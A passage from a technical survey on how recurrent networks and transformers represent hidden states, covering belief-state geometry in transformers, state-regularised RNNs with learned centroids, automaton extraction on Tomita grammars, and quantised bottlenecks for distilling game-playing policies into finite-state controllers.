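When they plotted the regression's outputs, they got the fractal. The transformer had received only tokens, never the conditions or the beliefs.

A regression from 64 numbers can find patterns that mean little, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal emerged gradually during training as the regression's error fell. Fitting the regression on 20 per cent of the data and testing it on the rest gave a similar error. They also shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the fractal but broke its link with what the transformer had read. The regression then put every point in the middle of the triangle.

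Mess3 is still a fairly easy case, because each belief gives a different prediction for the next token, so any network that predicts well must carry the information somewhere. The theory's bolder claim is that the network also separates beliefs that predict the same next token but differ about later ones. Consider a source that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. After 01, the next token is random. After 10, it is also a fifty-fifty guess, because either of the two tokens could have been the random one. If a 0 follows, the next token is certain to be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A network that had treated the two histories alike couldn't tell which to predict.

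Shai and colleagues tested this claim on a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two is 1. The distances between the transformer's encodings matched the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) far better than they matched the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The researchers found the full arrangement only by combining all the layers. This result is the best early evidence that networks encode beliefs beyond the next token, but the process has only 36 belief states, so an automaton with 36 states would track it exactly.

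### Readable beliefs and used beliefs

A regression can recover a belief that the network never uses. Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they had not tested whether the transformer updates beliefs.

Emneby and colleagues ran the missing test on the Mess3 transformer. They fitted the regression on every sequence of one to eight tokens, then changed the activations so that the regression's output moved to a new belief, and checked whether the transformer's next prediction changed to match. With ordinary least squares, the kind of regression used in 2024, these interventions had almost no effect on the predictions, even though the regression read beliefs from the activations almost perfectly.

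The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. Along each main direction of variation in the activations, the weight is

w = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of samples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares sets λ to zero, so a direction in which the activations barely vary can get an enormous weight from a trace of covariance. In this transformer, one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5 per cent of the squared weight. With a suitable penalty, the readout's error rose from 0.0001 to 0.004 and the fractal looked visibly distorted, but the error of the interventions fell from 0.21 to 0.002. So this transformer does use something close to a belief, while the sharpest picture of the fractal comes from directions that have no effect on its output.

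Another doubt is whether the result depends on training, since the hidden states of Kolen's untrained networks already fell into neat groups. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sources with four conditions and compared them with untrained copies. Regression recovered the beliefs from the trained transformers with R² between 0.78 and 0.93, and about equally well from the untrained ones. Beliefs about these sources depend mostly on the last few tokens, and even random weights pass those along. This explanation fits the 2024 experiment less well, since the error there fell during training, perhaps because Mess3 keeps its condition for longer.

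The same study also tried to summarise the transformers with four discrete states, found by k-means. When tokens revealed the condition, replacing activations with others from the same cluster barely changed the output, while using activations from a different cluster changed it a lot. The difference shrank as the tokens became less informative and nearly vanished in the hardest setting. This is expected if the activations encode beliefs, since informative tokens keep beliefs near the corners of their space and uninformative ones leave them spread out in the middle. However, the hardest setting is weak evidence because training stopped once a transformer was within 0.02 nats (a unit of information) of the best possible prediction. With the published probabilities, even perfect knowledge of the condition improves prediction by slightly less than that, so a transformer that had learned only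 how common each token is could have met the threshold.

### Five sources at once

If a source has many independent parts, a single belief about all of them needs a very large number of probabilities. For two machines with three conditions each, a joint belief lists a probability for each of the nine combinations. If the machines are independent, two lists of three are enough, because multiplying them gives the nine. The probabilities in each list must add up to one, so the joint belief varies in eight dimensions, while the two lists together vary in four.

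In 2026, Shai and colleagues built a source from five such parts, three of them Mess3 processes. Each token stood for one combination of the parts' outputs, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens, plus one to mark the start. The tokens were plain numbers, with nothing to indicate the five parts. The two kinds of belief then differ greatly in size:

joint: 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions

factored: 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 dimensions

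The factored belief loses no information as long as each token's matrix is a product of one matrix per part, because independent beliefs then stay independent after every update.

The transformers learned to factor their beliefs. Before training, about 100 dimensions were needed to account for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations. Training reduced this to 11, whereas a joint belief would have needed 135. Most of the experiments used a residual stream of 120 numbers, which is too narrow for the joint belief, but transformers with a stream of 480 numbers factored too. The parts also occupied nearly separate directions. The dimensions needed to vary each part on its own added up to 14, and all of these variations together took 12. Recurrent networks gave a similar but less sharp result; one with 64 units used about 16 dimensions.

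The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell which tokens are false, so beliefs about the different parts become correlated, and a factored belief becomes less accurate. At every noise level, with up to half of all tokens replaced, the transformers still dropped to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At the higher noise levels, they later expanded. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for factoring. Another possibility is that the correlations are weaker patterns and training picks up the strongest ones first. The 95 per cent measure would miss correlations encoded in the remaining 5 per cent.

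Networks may not always use separate directions for the separate parts of a source either. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a small transformer on a similar source with five parts and found that several of the parts shared the same directions.

A transformer also cannot apply the update rule one token at a time, because it has no running state to update. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues propose that a transformer's attention heads carry out a partial version of the update in parallel, and they derive the expected attention patterns from the theory.

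### Evidence that adds up

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) tested whether belief updating extends to cases left out of training. Their data came in groups of three tokens, a cause and two effects in random order. Each token had a value of plus or minus, and each effect matched the cause's value with probability p, which was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the context. Every context had its own six tokens.

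An ideal observer who has seen only effects adds up log-odds. Each effect contributes

λ = log(p / (1 − p))

in favour of its own value. With p = 0.8, one plus makes the odds 4 to 1 that the cause is plus. Two make them 16 to 1, and a plus and a minus cancel out.

In one context, the transformers were never trained to predict the cause after both effects. Their predictions there were still far closer to the correct probabilities than a random baseline's, though about ten times less accurate, by the study's measure, than their predictions overall. Interventions on the activations changed the predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

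This task has only a handful of possible beliefs, so a finite automaton could describe the trained behaviour. But a list of states gives no reason to expect the right answer in a case left out of training, whereas the view that the network adds up evidence does. Hewitt and colleagues' bracket networks raised the same problem for the automaton view.

### Where this leaves the other two views

On parity and the Tomita grammars, the belief view and the automaton view agree. The input determines the automaton's state, so every belief is certain and there is one belief per state. Van Rossem and Saxe's account of merging also applies to beliefs. Two histories should merge if they give the same probabilities for every continuation. In the two-condition machine above, histories with different numbers of 1s since the last 0 never give the same probabilities for every continuation.

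The views conflict when the tokens leave doubt about which state the source is in. The source is still a finite machine, but its diagram does not describe the network. An automaton extracted from the network would be an approximation, and finer clusters would give it more states, as Kolen warned. However, continuity causes much less trouble here than in Kolen's chaotic example. Grouping two nearby beliefs does little harm because they assign nearly the same probability to every possible continuation.

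The explanation is also still short, consisting of one matrix per token. The probability of a whole string is the starting belief multiplied by each token's matrix in turn, with the entries of the result added up. Wei and colleagues' weighted automata use the same kind of calculation. The explanation needs a finite number of dimensions, but it does not need a finite set of conditions. No hidden Markov model with finitely many conditions can generate the two parts of the 2026 source that are not Mess3 processes, yet three numbers are enough to summarize everything in their past that helps predict their future.

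The objection from growing memory still applies. Shai and colleagues note that balanced parentheses require a hidden Markov model with an infinite chain of conditions, which a pushdown automaton summarizes much better.

### Natural text

In all these experiments, the researchers built the source themselves, so they could compute the correct belief. Nobody can compute it for English, so researchers have to use weaker checks when they test large language models.

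Some studies use a simple source. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2 long lists of random numbers from a bell curve. The activations for different averages lay along a smooth curve. When the average jumped from 300 to 700, the model's predictions moved quickly to the new value but took about 300 tokens to narrow again. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found a similar curve in Llama 3.1 8B for questions about days of the week. Moving the activations along the curve took the answer through neighbouring days in order, while moving them in a straight line made it jump. This is good evidence that the model uses the curve, although a day of the week is the answer to a question, not the hidden condition of a source.

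In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave a language model real stories and asked it after each sentence to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was, from 0 to 10. A linear readout of the activations predicted the ratings, and interventions shifted them. There is no correct belief to compare the ratings with, so we can't tell from this study whether the model updates them as an ideal observer would.

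Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, produced ordinary prose with a known source. While one language model wrote, Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions, which a hidden Markov model chose by moving around a ring. A second model, trained only on the resulting text, encoded the correct belief about the current direction with R² = 0.49. A control model, trained on text that used the same eight directions without the ring, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore reflects recognising each direction from its effect on the words, and only the remaining 0.08 can be attributed to learning how the source moves. Jerpelea did not test whether the second model uses these beliefs.

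Levinson searched Gemma-2-9B for beliefs that nobody had planted and found 13 candidates, each a group of features whose combined activity filled a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. In five of them, a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. This is a weak test, because several features together will often beat one. Levinson could test only one of the five by intervention, because the corners of the other four had no meaning clear enough to check. The corners of the one tested seemed to stand for first, second and third person. Interventions moved the model's text towards the intended corner with a score of 0.42, but randomly assembled groups of features scored as high as 0.36. The group predicted better than single features near the corners but not in the interior, where a graded belief should matter most.

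## Training a recurrent network to use a fixed set of states

Extraction looks for automaton states in a network that nobody trained to have any. The network may not have them, since some of van Rossem and Saxe's networks fitted their training data perfectly but still stored a memorised tree. In *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang and Niepert (2019) built a short list of states into the network before training it, a method called state regularisation. Wang and colleagues extended it in 2022. They wanted an automaton that a researcher could read directly off the trained network, and hoped the network would also handle long inputs better.

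### One step of a regularised network

A state-regularised network has k additional vectors, s₁ to sₖ, called centroids. Each has as many entries as the hidden state. The centroids start as random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and training adjusts them along with the other weights. At every step the network does three things:

1. It computes a provisional vector uₜ from the previous hidden state and the current symbol, exactly as an ordinary recurrent network would.
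2. It takes the dot product of uₜ with each centroid (multiplying matching entries and adding up the results) and converts the k dot products into probabilities:

   αᵢ = exp(uₜ · sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uₜ · sⱼ / τ)

3. It sets the new hidden state, either by drawing one centroid at random with these probabilities or by mixing them all:

   hₜ = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₖsₖ

When the temperature τ is low, nearly all the probability goes to the centroid with the largest dot product, but the probabilities become nearly equal when τ is high.

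Take two centroids, s₁ = (1, 0) and s₂ = (0, 1), and two histories that lead to slightly different provisional vectors:

| Provisional vector | Dot products | Mixture at τ = 1 | Mixture at τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.8 and 0.3 | (0.622, 0.378) | (0.99995, 0.00005) |
| (0.7, 0.4) | 0.7 and 0.4 | (0.574, 0.426) | (0.998, 0.002) |

At the low temperature, both histories end up almost exactly at s₁, so the hidden state keeps almost no information about the difference between them. At τ = 1, both hidden states lie well between the centroids and differ by 0.048 in each entry, and this difference can still affect the next step. If the network sampled one centroid instead of mixing them, the first history would lead to s₁ about 62 per cent of the time and to s₂ otherwise.

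How certain the transitions are depends on the length of the centroids as well as the temperature τ. Making both centroids ten times longer changes the probabilities exactly as dividing τ by ten would, so a network can learn near-certain transitions at τ = 1 by lengthening its centroids.

Sampling a centroid makes the network hard to train by gradient descent. A small change in the weights usually leaves the drawn centroid the same and occasionally swaps it for another, so there is no useful gradient. Wang and colleagues tried two nearly discrete substitutes, a softmax at a very low temperature and the Gumbel softmax, which imitates a random draw by adding random noise to each dot product before applying the softmax. But they used the mixture at τ = 1 for most of their experiments.

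### Two theorems and what they leave out

Wang and Niepert proved that a network that samples its centroids makes transitions exactly as a probabilistic automaton does, with one state per centroid. After each draw, the hidden state is one of the k centroids. The next provisional vector depends only on that centroid and the incoming symbol, and so do the next probabilities. All of these probabilities can be listed in a table with a row for each centroid and a column for each symbol.

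They also proved that as τ approaches 0 the network becomes equivalent to a deterministic finite automaton, whether it samples or mixes. Write b for the largest dot product and bᵢ for any other. The ratio of their probabilities is

exp(−(b − bᵢ)/τ)

In the example's first row the gap is 0.5, so the ratio is 0.61 at τ = 1 and about 1 in 22,000 at τ = 0.05. As τ approaches 0, one centroid gets all the probability, unless two are exactly tied.

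Both theorems require that the network have no unbounded memory other than its hidden state. GRUs and Elman networks meet this condition, but LSTMs do not, because their cell state passes from step to step without going through the centroids. The proofs need a stricter condition, that the network carries nothing forward except the centroid. Even a bounded second vector would invalidate the proofs, because two histories could reach the same centroid with different values in that vector.

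Finite precision is enough to make any network a finite automaton, but the theorems give an automaton with only k states, where k may be 10 or 50.

Neither theorem covers the mixture at τ = 1. With two centroids, the hidden state can be anywhere on the line between them, and with 50 it can vary in up to 49 dimensions. The probabilities α resemble a belief state, but they are not an observer's beliefs about the sampling automaton, because the recurrent update is nonlinear. Feeding it a mixture of two centroids generally gives a different result from feeding it each centroid separately and averaging the results. A trained mixture network may still behave like an automaton if its hidden states stay close enough to the centroids, but only experiments can establish whether it does.

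### Reading off the diagram

To extract the automaton, Wang and Niepert run the trained network on a set of strings. At each step they note which centroid has the highest probability and count how often each symbol leads from one centroid to another. Then they keep the most frequent transition for each centroid and symbol. The method needs no clustering step, and the number of centroids, k, only has to be large enough.

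They tested this on the Tomita grammars, using GRUs with 100 units, 50 centroids and mixtures at τ = 1. For grammars 1 to 4 and 7, they recovered the correct minimal automaton every time. The networks had up to 50 states available but used only as many as the minimal automaton has. Van Rossem and Saxe's parity network, by contrast, kept several redundant copies of the "even" and "odd" states.

This success does not extend to grammars 5 and 6. Wang and Niepert applied the method only to grammars on which an ordinary GRU reached 100 per cent training accuracy within an hour, which excluded these two. They report in their supplement that the regularised GRU also fell short, with 97.2 per cent accuracy in training and 96.8 per cent in validation, and that the automaton they extracted was wrong. These are the two grammars in which every symbol rearranges the automaton's states without merging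 any. In grammar 5, for instance, each 0 flips one parity and each 1 flips the other. Later input therefore never corrects a mistake about the current state, which makes these grammars the most demanding of the seven for a method meant to keep states apart.

The problem may be training rather than the centroids, because *DeepDFA* (2024) reports similar trouble with ordinary networks. A two-layer GRU yielded the right automaton for grammar 5, but no network in the study learned grammar 6, and the automata extracted for it had at least 42 states instead of 3. Weiss and colleagues recovered all seven grammars, and Merrill and Tsilivis recovered the first six, so recurrent networks can learn grammars 5 and 6.

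The extraction also still relies on a majority vote, the step that hid conflicts in the older clustering methods. The vote is harmless at a temperature near zero, because each centroid and symbol has only one possible destination, but it can matter at τ = 1. For example, in *Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration with Finite-State Probabilistic RNNs*, Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2020) added Gumbel noise to the transitions and let the network learn its own temperature. After 50,000 training steps on the third Tomita grammar, they could already extract the correct automaton. But when the network read a 1 in one of its states, it gave the correct next state a probability of only 53 per cent, so the automaton described the network poorly at that point even though it recognised the right language.

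After 250,000 steps, nearly all transitions were close to certain, and the network was using five of its ten centroids, the same as the number of states in the minimal automaton. The temperature had fallen only from 2.98 to 1.61, which supports the point about centroid length, since it shows that a network can become almost deterministic at a temperature well above zero.

In the same study, they trained networks on data from two small probabilistic automata and tried to recover the probabilities. After one state and symbol, the source automaton accepted with probability 0.3 and the extracted one with probability 0.29. However, they had fixed half the centroids as accepting and half as rejecting beforehand, so the network did not have to learn that division.

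For the deterministic grammars, Wang and Niepert judged success by whether the diagram was correct. Their validation strings had at most 28 symbols, and they do not report comparing the automaton with the network on much longer ones. A network can fail on long strings and still yield a perfect automaton, as in the first section. Regularisation should make this failure less likely, because each step pulls the hidden state back towards the centroids before errors can build up, but this is not guaranteed with mixtures at τ = 1.

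### Leaving the counting to the cell state

A fixed set of states is too small for an LSTM to match nested parentheses. Wang and Niepert reasoned that restricting the hidden state would force the network to use its cell state as memory, leaving the hidden state to act as a small controller.

They had reason to think that a network would not divide the work this way unless training pushed it to. In *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks*, Hao, Merrill and colleagues (2018) gave networks an external stack. The networks controlled by an LSTM, which has its own memory, tended not to use the stack as a stack, and often found approximate solutions that treated it as unstructured storage.

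A controller also has to be able to consult its memory. A pushdown automaton reads the top of its stack at every move, but an ordinary LSTM's gates do not depend directly on the cell state. Once the hidden state is limited to a few centroids, the gates lose most of their information about the count. Wang and Niepert therefore added peephole connections, an older modification that gives each gate access to the cell state. The forget gate, for example, becomes

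forgetₜ = σ(W xₜ + R hₜ₋₁ + p ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + b)

where σ squashes each entry into the range from 0 to 1, W and R are weight matrices, b is a constant vector, and p ⊙ cₜ₋₁ multiplies each cell-state entry by its own learned weight.

They trained networks with five centroids on parentheses mixed with letters, nested at most 5 deep, and used strings of depth 6 to 10 to decide when to stop training. The table shows the error rates in per cent. The last column is for networks trained on 1,008 strings, and the others are for networks trained on 22,286.

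| Test strings | LSTM | Regularised | Regularised, with peepholes | Regularised, with peepholes, small training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, up to 200 symbols | 0.2 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Depth 10, up to 200 symbols | 20.7 | 22.7 | 0.4 | 13.8 |
| Depth 20, up to 1,000 symbols | 54.3 | 54.0 | 2.0 | 38.0 |

An error of 2 per cent at four times the training depth is impressive. But regularisation alone did not reduce the error at depth 20, and it increased the error at depth 5. The table does not include an LSTM with peepholes and no regularisation, so the improvement could come largely from the peepholes.

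*Counting in Language with RNNs* (Fun, Bokhnyak and Zuppichini, 2018) provides some evidence on that missing column. The researchers trained 20 peephole LSTMs, each with two units, on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 10. Two of the 20 were still right at n = 100,000, where testing stopped. The others reached n = 18 on average, slightly less than LSTMs without peepholes. So a peephole LSTM can learn to count almost perfectly without regularisation, but it seldom does. Regularisation might make this more common, which Wang and Niepert could have tested by training many networks with and without it.

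In two other experiments they did include all four combinations. One used palindromes, strings of letters followed by their own reversal. The networks trained on strings of up to 25 symbols, about half of them palindromes. The other used film reviews cut to ten words for training and tested on longer ones. The table again gives errors in per cent:

| Test | LSTM | Regularised only | Peepholes only | Both |
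|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palindromes, up to 100 symbols | 31.2 | 28.0 | 28.4 | 10.5 |
| Palindromes, up to 200 symbols | 42.0 | 36.0 | 36.2 | 16.7 |
| Palindromes, up to 500 symbols | 47.7 | 44.6 | 41.5 | 29.8 |
| Film reviews, 200 words | 33.2 | 32.9 | 30.1 | 26.2 |

On palindromes of up to 100 symbols, each change alone reduces error by about 3 points, and the two together reduce it by 21. This is the best evidence that regularisation has its own effect, and it is consistent with the idea that the controller needs both a restricted state and access to its memory.

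It is weaker evidence for the further claim that the network works like a deterministic pushdown automaton. No such automaton can recognise these palindromes, because nothing marks the middle of the string, where the machine would have to switch from pushing to popping. The network can therefore only be approximating the task, and its error nearly triples between 100 and 500 symbols. Parentheses of a single kind don't test for a stack either, since a counter is enough to match them.

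### Two hidden values and a counter

The evidence that counting moves into the cell state is mainly plots. Wang and Niepert trained an LSTM with ten units on the parentheses, with and without the changes, and plotted the hidden and cell states over one input. In the ordinary LSTM, the number of open parentheses was visible mostly in the hidden state and less clearly in the cell state, and both vectors drifted over the string. In the regularised network with peepholes, one entry of the cell state rose and fell cleanly with the nesting depth, while the hidden state switched between two values, "accept" and "reject". On the string `(())`, such a network would count 1, 2, 1, 0 and move to "accept" only at the end.

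When they varied the number of centroids from 2 to 50, the network still used mostly two, and they conclude that the number matters little. But with the small training set, the error at depth 10 was 3.8 per cent with two centroids and between 12.8 and 15.4 per cent with more.

*Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) suggests why a restricted hidden state would help an LSTM count. If the hidden state hardly changes, neither do the gates, so the network adds the same amount to the cell state each time. Weiss and colleagues' LSTM eventually failed on aⁿbⁿ because its steps were uneven. However, an unchanging hidden state gives the final classifier little information. Wang and Niepert avoid this problem by adding an end symbol, after which the network updates once more without the centroids so that the classifier can use the cell state too.

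The two-value picture may be incomplete. Two states and one counter are not quite enough for this language. On `())(` the count runs 1, 0, −1, 0 and ends where a balanced string would, so the network must also record that the count went below zero. It could do this in another entry of the cell state, but the plots don't establish that. The hidden state is also a mixture of centroids rather than exactly one. In a larger network of the same kind, with 100 units, the most likely centroid had an average probability of 0.83 and the next most likely had 0.16. Such a mixture could carry information about depth. To test whether the network uses the mixture this way, one could replace each mixture with its most likely centroid and check whether the network still counts.

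LSTMs can also learn to count in their cell state without regularisation. Weiss and colleagues had already seen ordinary LSTMs do so on aⁿbⁿ. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) describes an ordinary LSTM that learned to track six interleaved kinds of parentheses, each balanced separately, with six of its eight cell-state entries acting as separate counters. Regularisation probably makes this solution cleaner, and perhaps easier to find.

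### What discreteness costs

Wang and colleagues compared mixtures with the nearly discrete variants on two tasks without a known automaton. One was to classify full-length film reviews as positive or negative, and the other was to recognise handwritten digits from their 784 pixels, fed in one at a time. The regularised networks all had peepholes, with 10 centroids for the reviews and 100 for the digits.

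| Network | Error on reviews (%) | Error on digits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 10.1 | 2.3 |
| LSTM with peepholes | 10.3 | 1.5 |
| Regularised, mixture at τ = 1 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Regularised, low-temperature softmax | 11.1 | 4.1 |
| Regularised, Gumbel softmax | 11.0 | 6.7 |

The mixture beat the ordinary LSTM on both tasks, while the variants closest to an automaton did worse than a network with no regularisation. On the digits, the nearly discrete networks made five to eight times as many errors as the mixture. Pulling the hidden state towards centroids therefore seems to help, unless the state is forced to land on one.

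One possible reason is limited capacity, since a choice among ten centroids passes on at most 3.3 bits per step, whereas a mixture of ten can vary in nine continuous dimensions. The other is that gradient descent works poorly with discrete choices. Better training methods could remove the second problem, but the first calls for more states and hence a larger diagram. Wang and colleagues don't report results for the discrete variants with other numbers of centroids, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. No such drop in performance appeared on the Tomita grammars, but those need only a handful of states.

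The conflict between training by gradient descent and using discrete states is much older than state regularisation. *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton* (2017) describes a network that can push a fraction of a symbol, such as 0.6, onto an external stack. Fractional pushes make the stack differentiable, so gradient descent can train the network. The researchers round the states to discrete values only after training.

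The finite part of the network may also explain little about how it classifies film reviews. In a regularised LSTM with peepholes, words such as "worst" and "terrible" led to one centroid with an average probability of about 1, apparently whatever came before them. A state that the latest strong word can overwrite is a poor record of a whole review. Wang and Niepert found that a two-layer version classified reviews better when the final classifier received only the cell state than when it received only the hidden state. Much of the information used to classify a review therefore builds up in the cell state, which is not restricted to a fixed set of states.

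In the copying task, the network reads ten symbols, each drawn from a set of eight, and has to reproduce them after a gap of 100 or 500 blanks. The regularised LSTM with peepholes learned faster than the ordinary one at the shorter gap and did better at the longer one. There are 8¹⁰, or about a billion, possible messages, and the networks had at most 20 centroids. Here too, the identity of the leading centroid could not hold the message, so whatever the network retained of it must have been in the cell state or in the exact proportions of the mixture.

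In a test on Wikipedia text, Wang and Niepert used 1,000 centroids. This lowered the perplexity of the LSTM with peepholes, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next word, from 86.9 to 81.3. LSTMs with attention did better, reaching about 76. A diagram with 1,000 states and a vocabulary of 77,000 words would also be too large for anyone to understand.

The noisy version from 2020 was less accurate than an LSTM, but its confidence was closer to its actual accuracy. With two centroids, its error on film reviews was 10.95 per cent, against 10.42 for the LSTM. With five centroids, its error on classifying heartbeats was 2.12 per cent, against 1.40. The average gap between confidence and accuracy on the reviews was 0.89 percentage points, compared with 3.64 for the LSTM. Rescaling confidence after training, a standard correction, removes much of that advantage. The LSTM's gap falls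 to 1.19 and the noisy network's rises to 1.00. On the heartbeats, the corrected LSTM had the smaller gap.

The networks that succeeded on these tasks were also LSTMs, which the theorems don't cover. Wang and colleagues tried the same regularisation on two networks that the theorems do cover. The error was 13.6 per cent for a GRU and 31.9 per cent for an Elman network, apparently on the film reviews, and neither converged on the digits in the training time that the LSTM needed. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the LSTM's cell state is important.

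Adding centroids to an LSTM with peepholes made each pass through the shortened reviews take about 14 per cent longer. The slowdown would be greater for newer recurrent models such as Mamba and its relatives, because a softmax over centroids at every step would break the linear update that lets engineers train them in parallel. But *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the same linearity is why many such models fail to track states over arbitrary lengths.

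## Other ways to force discrete states, and whether the result explains the original network

Besides learned centroids, researchers have tried several ways to make a network's states discrete. The crudest is to round every hidden unit to 0 or 1.

### Rounding and clustering during training

In 1993, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth forced discrete states by moving the network's hidden state to the nearest corner of a cube at each step, so a network with n units had at most 2ⁿ states. Das and Mozer point out in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction* that gradient descent then has no gradient to follow. Sampled centroids have the same problem.

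Clustering the hidden states after training avoids this problem, but the states may not form natural clusters, because nothing in training asked them to. Das and Mozer's own network, DOLCE, therefore clusters at every step while it trains. It treats each hidden state h as one of a finite set of true states c₁, c₂ and so on, plus bell-curve noise that comes from inaccurate weights. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each true state, and the network replaces h with the average:

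new h = Σᵢ cᵢ · P(true state i | h)

Suppose the true states are 0 and 1, equally likely beforehand, and h is 0.3. If the noise has variance 1, the new value is 0.45, which is not close to either state. If the variance is 0.04, the new value is 0.007.

When all the true states have the same length, prior probability and noise, this formula is the same as Wang and Niepert's mixture of centroids, with the variance as the temperature. But Wang and Niepert mostly kept the temperature at 1, whereas DOLCE ties the noise to the training error, so the states become fully discrete as the error reaches zero. DOLCE also starts with more states than it should need and penalises the entropy of their prior probabilities. This entropy is the average number of bits needed to name a state, so the penalty favours a short description and removes unnecessary states.

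Das and Mozer trained networks on the Tomita grammars with only 50 to 150 strings of at most 10 symbols, then tested them on 3,000 new strings. DOLCE made fewer errors on average than a network without clustering, a network with rigid rounding and a network clustered after training. Das and Mozer replaced runs that failed to fit the training data, so the comparison doesn't measure how often each method fails to train.

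### Noise and limits on stretching

Training with noise is a gentler approach. By Casey's theorem, a network that tolerates noise perfectly must keep a separate region for each automaton state, so noise during training should encourage such regions to form. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) reports that they do. The researchers added noise to the activations of the recurrent units, and could reduce every trained network to an automaton that recognised the right language, with no rounding step in the network. In a network trained to add numbers in base 4, only one recurrent unit fed back into the recurrent layer. It presumably stores the carry, the only information needed from one column to the next.

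*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026) instead penalises the spectral norm of the weights, the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector. A small norm brings hidden states closer together at each step. The penalty has to be mild, because if it made every update a contraction, the network would remember only recent symbols, as Hammer and Tiňo proved.

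A transducer is an automaton that writes output as it reads. Ginn and colleagues wanted transducers for practical language tasks such as inflecting words, so they clustered a network's hidden states with k-means and split any cluster that had conflicting transitions. Their transducers nearly always beat two classical algorithms that learn directly from examples. In Akan, they inflected 97.5 per cent of test words correctly, against 61.5 per cent for the better classical algorithm and 100 per cent for a handwritten transducer. In Tagalog, they reached only 38.3 per cent, against 77.8 per cent for the handwritten one.

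Accuracy was lower for turning spelling into pronunciation, ranging from 5.7 to 59.8 per cent across 15 languages. A network that reads from left to right has to output a sound for the "c" in "cat" or "cent" before it reads the next letter.

The transducers can also be large. The one for Cebuano has 280 states, while a handwritten one with the same accuracy, 86.5 per cent, has 30. Tuning took about a day on one graphics processor for the largest datasets, compared with roughly forty hours for an expert to write a transducer. Ginn and colleagues say that the spectral penalty made extraction more robust, but none of their three ablations (experiments that remove or replace one component) tests that claim.

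### A bottleneck in a trained policy

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, start from a network that someone has already trained. Their networks are policies, which choose actions in a game or another environment. The method has five steps:

1. Run the trained policy and record its hidden states and its internal features of what it observes.
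2. Train two small networks, one for each kind of vector, to compress a vector into a code and rebuild it. Each entry of the code must be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert these "quantised bottlenecks" into the policy, so that its memory and observations have to pass through the codes.
4. If performance drops, fine-tune the combined network to match the action probabilities of the original.
5. List the codes that occur, treat each memory code as a state, and minimise the resulting machine.

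Rounding has the same gradient problem here as in 1993. Koul and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, which rounds when computing the output but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. Suppose an entry is 0.6, which rounds to 1, and a lower output would reduce the error. The true gradient is zero, but the straight-through gradient lowers the entry a little at each update until it falls below 0.5 and rounds to 0. This works quite well in practice, but the gradient is biased because it is computed as if the network had no rounding.

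They also replace the usual tanh with

φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)

whose slope at zero is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. An entry can therefore settle near 0, where tanh is at its steepest.

The method found the correct minimal automaton for five of the seven Tomita grammars with a bottleneck of either 8 or 16 entries. For grammar 5, the 16-entry bottleneck gave the correct four states, but the 8-entry bottleneck gave 115 states and 96 per cent accuracy. For grammar 6, the machines had 11 or 12 states instead of 3.

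The Atari games are a harder test because nobody knew in advance what the machine should look like. The table gives the best-scoring machine for each of four games:

| Game | Original score | After insertion | After fine-tuning | States before minimising | States after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373 | 3 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 |
| Breakout | 773 | 32 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 |
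| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 520 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 |

The Breakout machine lost points in a rare situation. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The original policy presses it, but the machine waits until time runs out.

### Distilling a policy into a small controller

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, find three faults in quantised bottlenecks. The number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of the code, so a code of 64 three-valued entries allows about 3 × 10³⁰ states. The memory can't make random transitions, which some good policies need. The straight-through gradient is also biased.

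Their remedy is a second network, a surrogate, whose memory is a choice among a fixed number of states. At each step it computes a vector p with one score per state, then applies the Gumbel softmax that Wang and colleagues also tried:

y = softmax((p + g)/τ)

Here g is random noise. The temperature τ falls during training, so y approaches a random draw of a single state. The researchers train the surrogate to imitate the original policy's actions on about a million recorded steps. To read off the controller, they feed it every combination of state and observation and write down the resulting probabilities.

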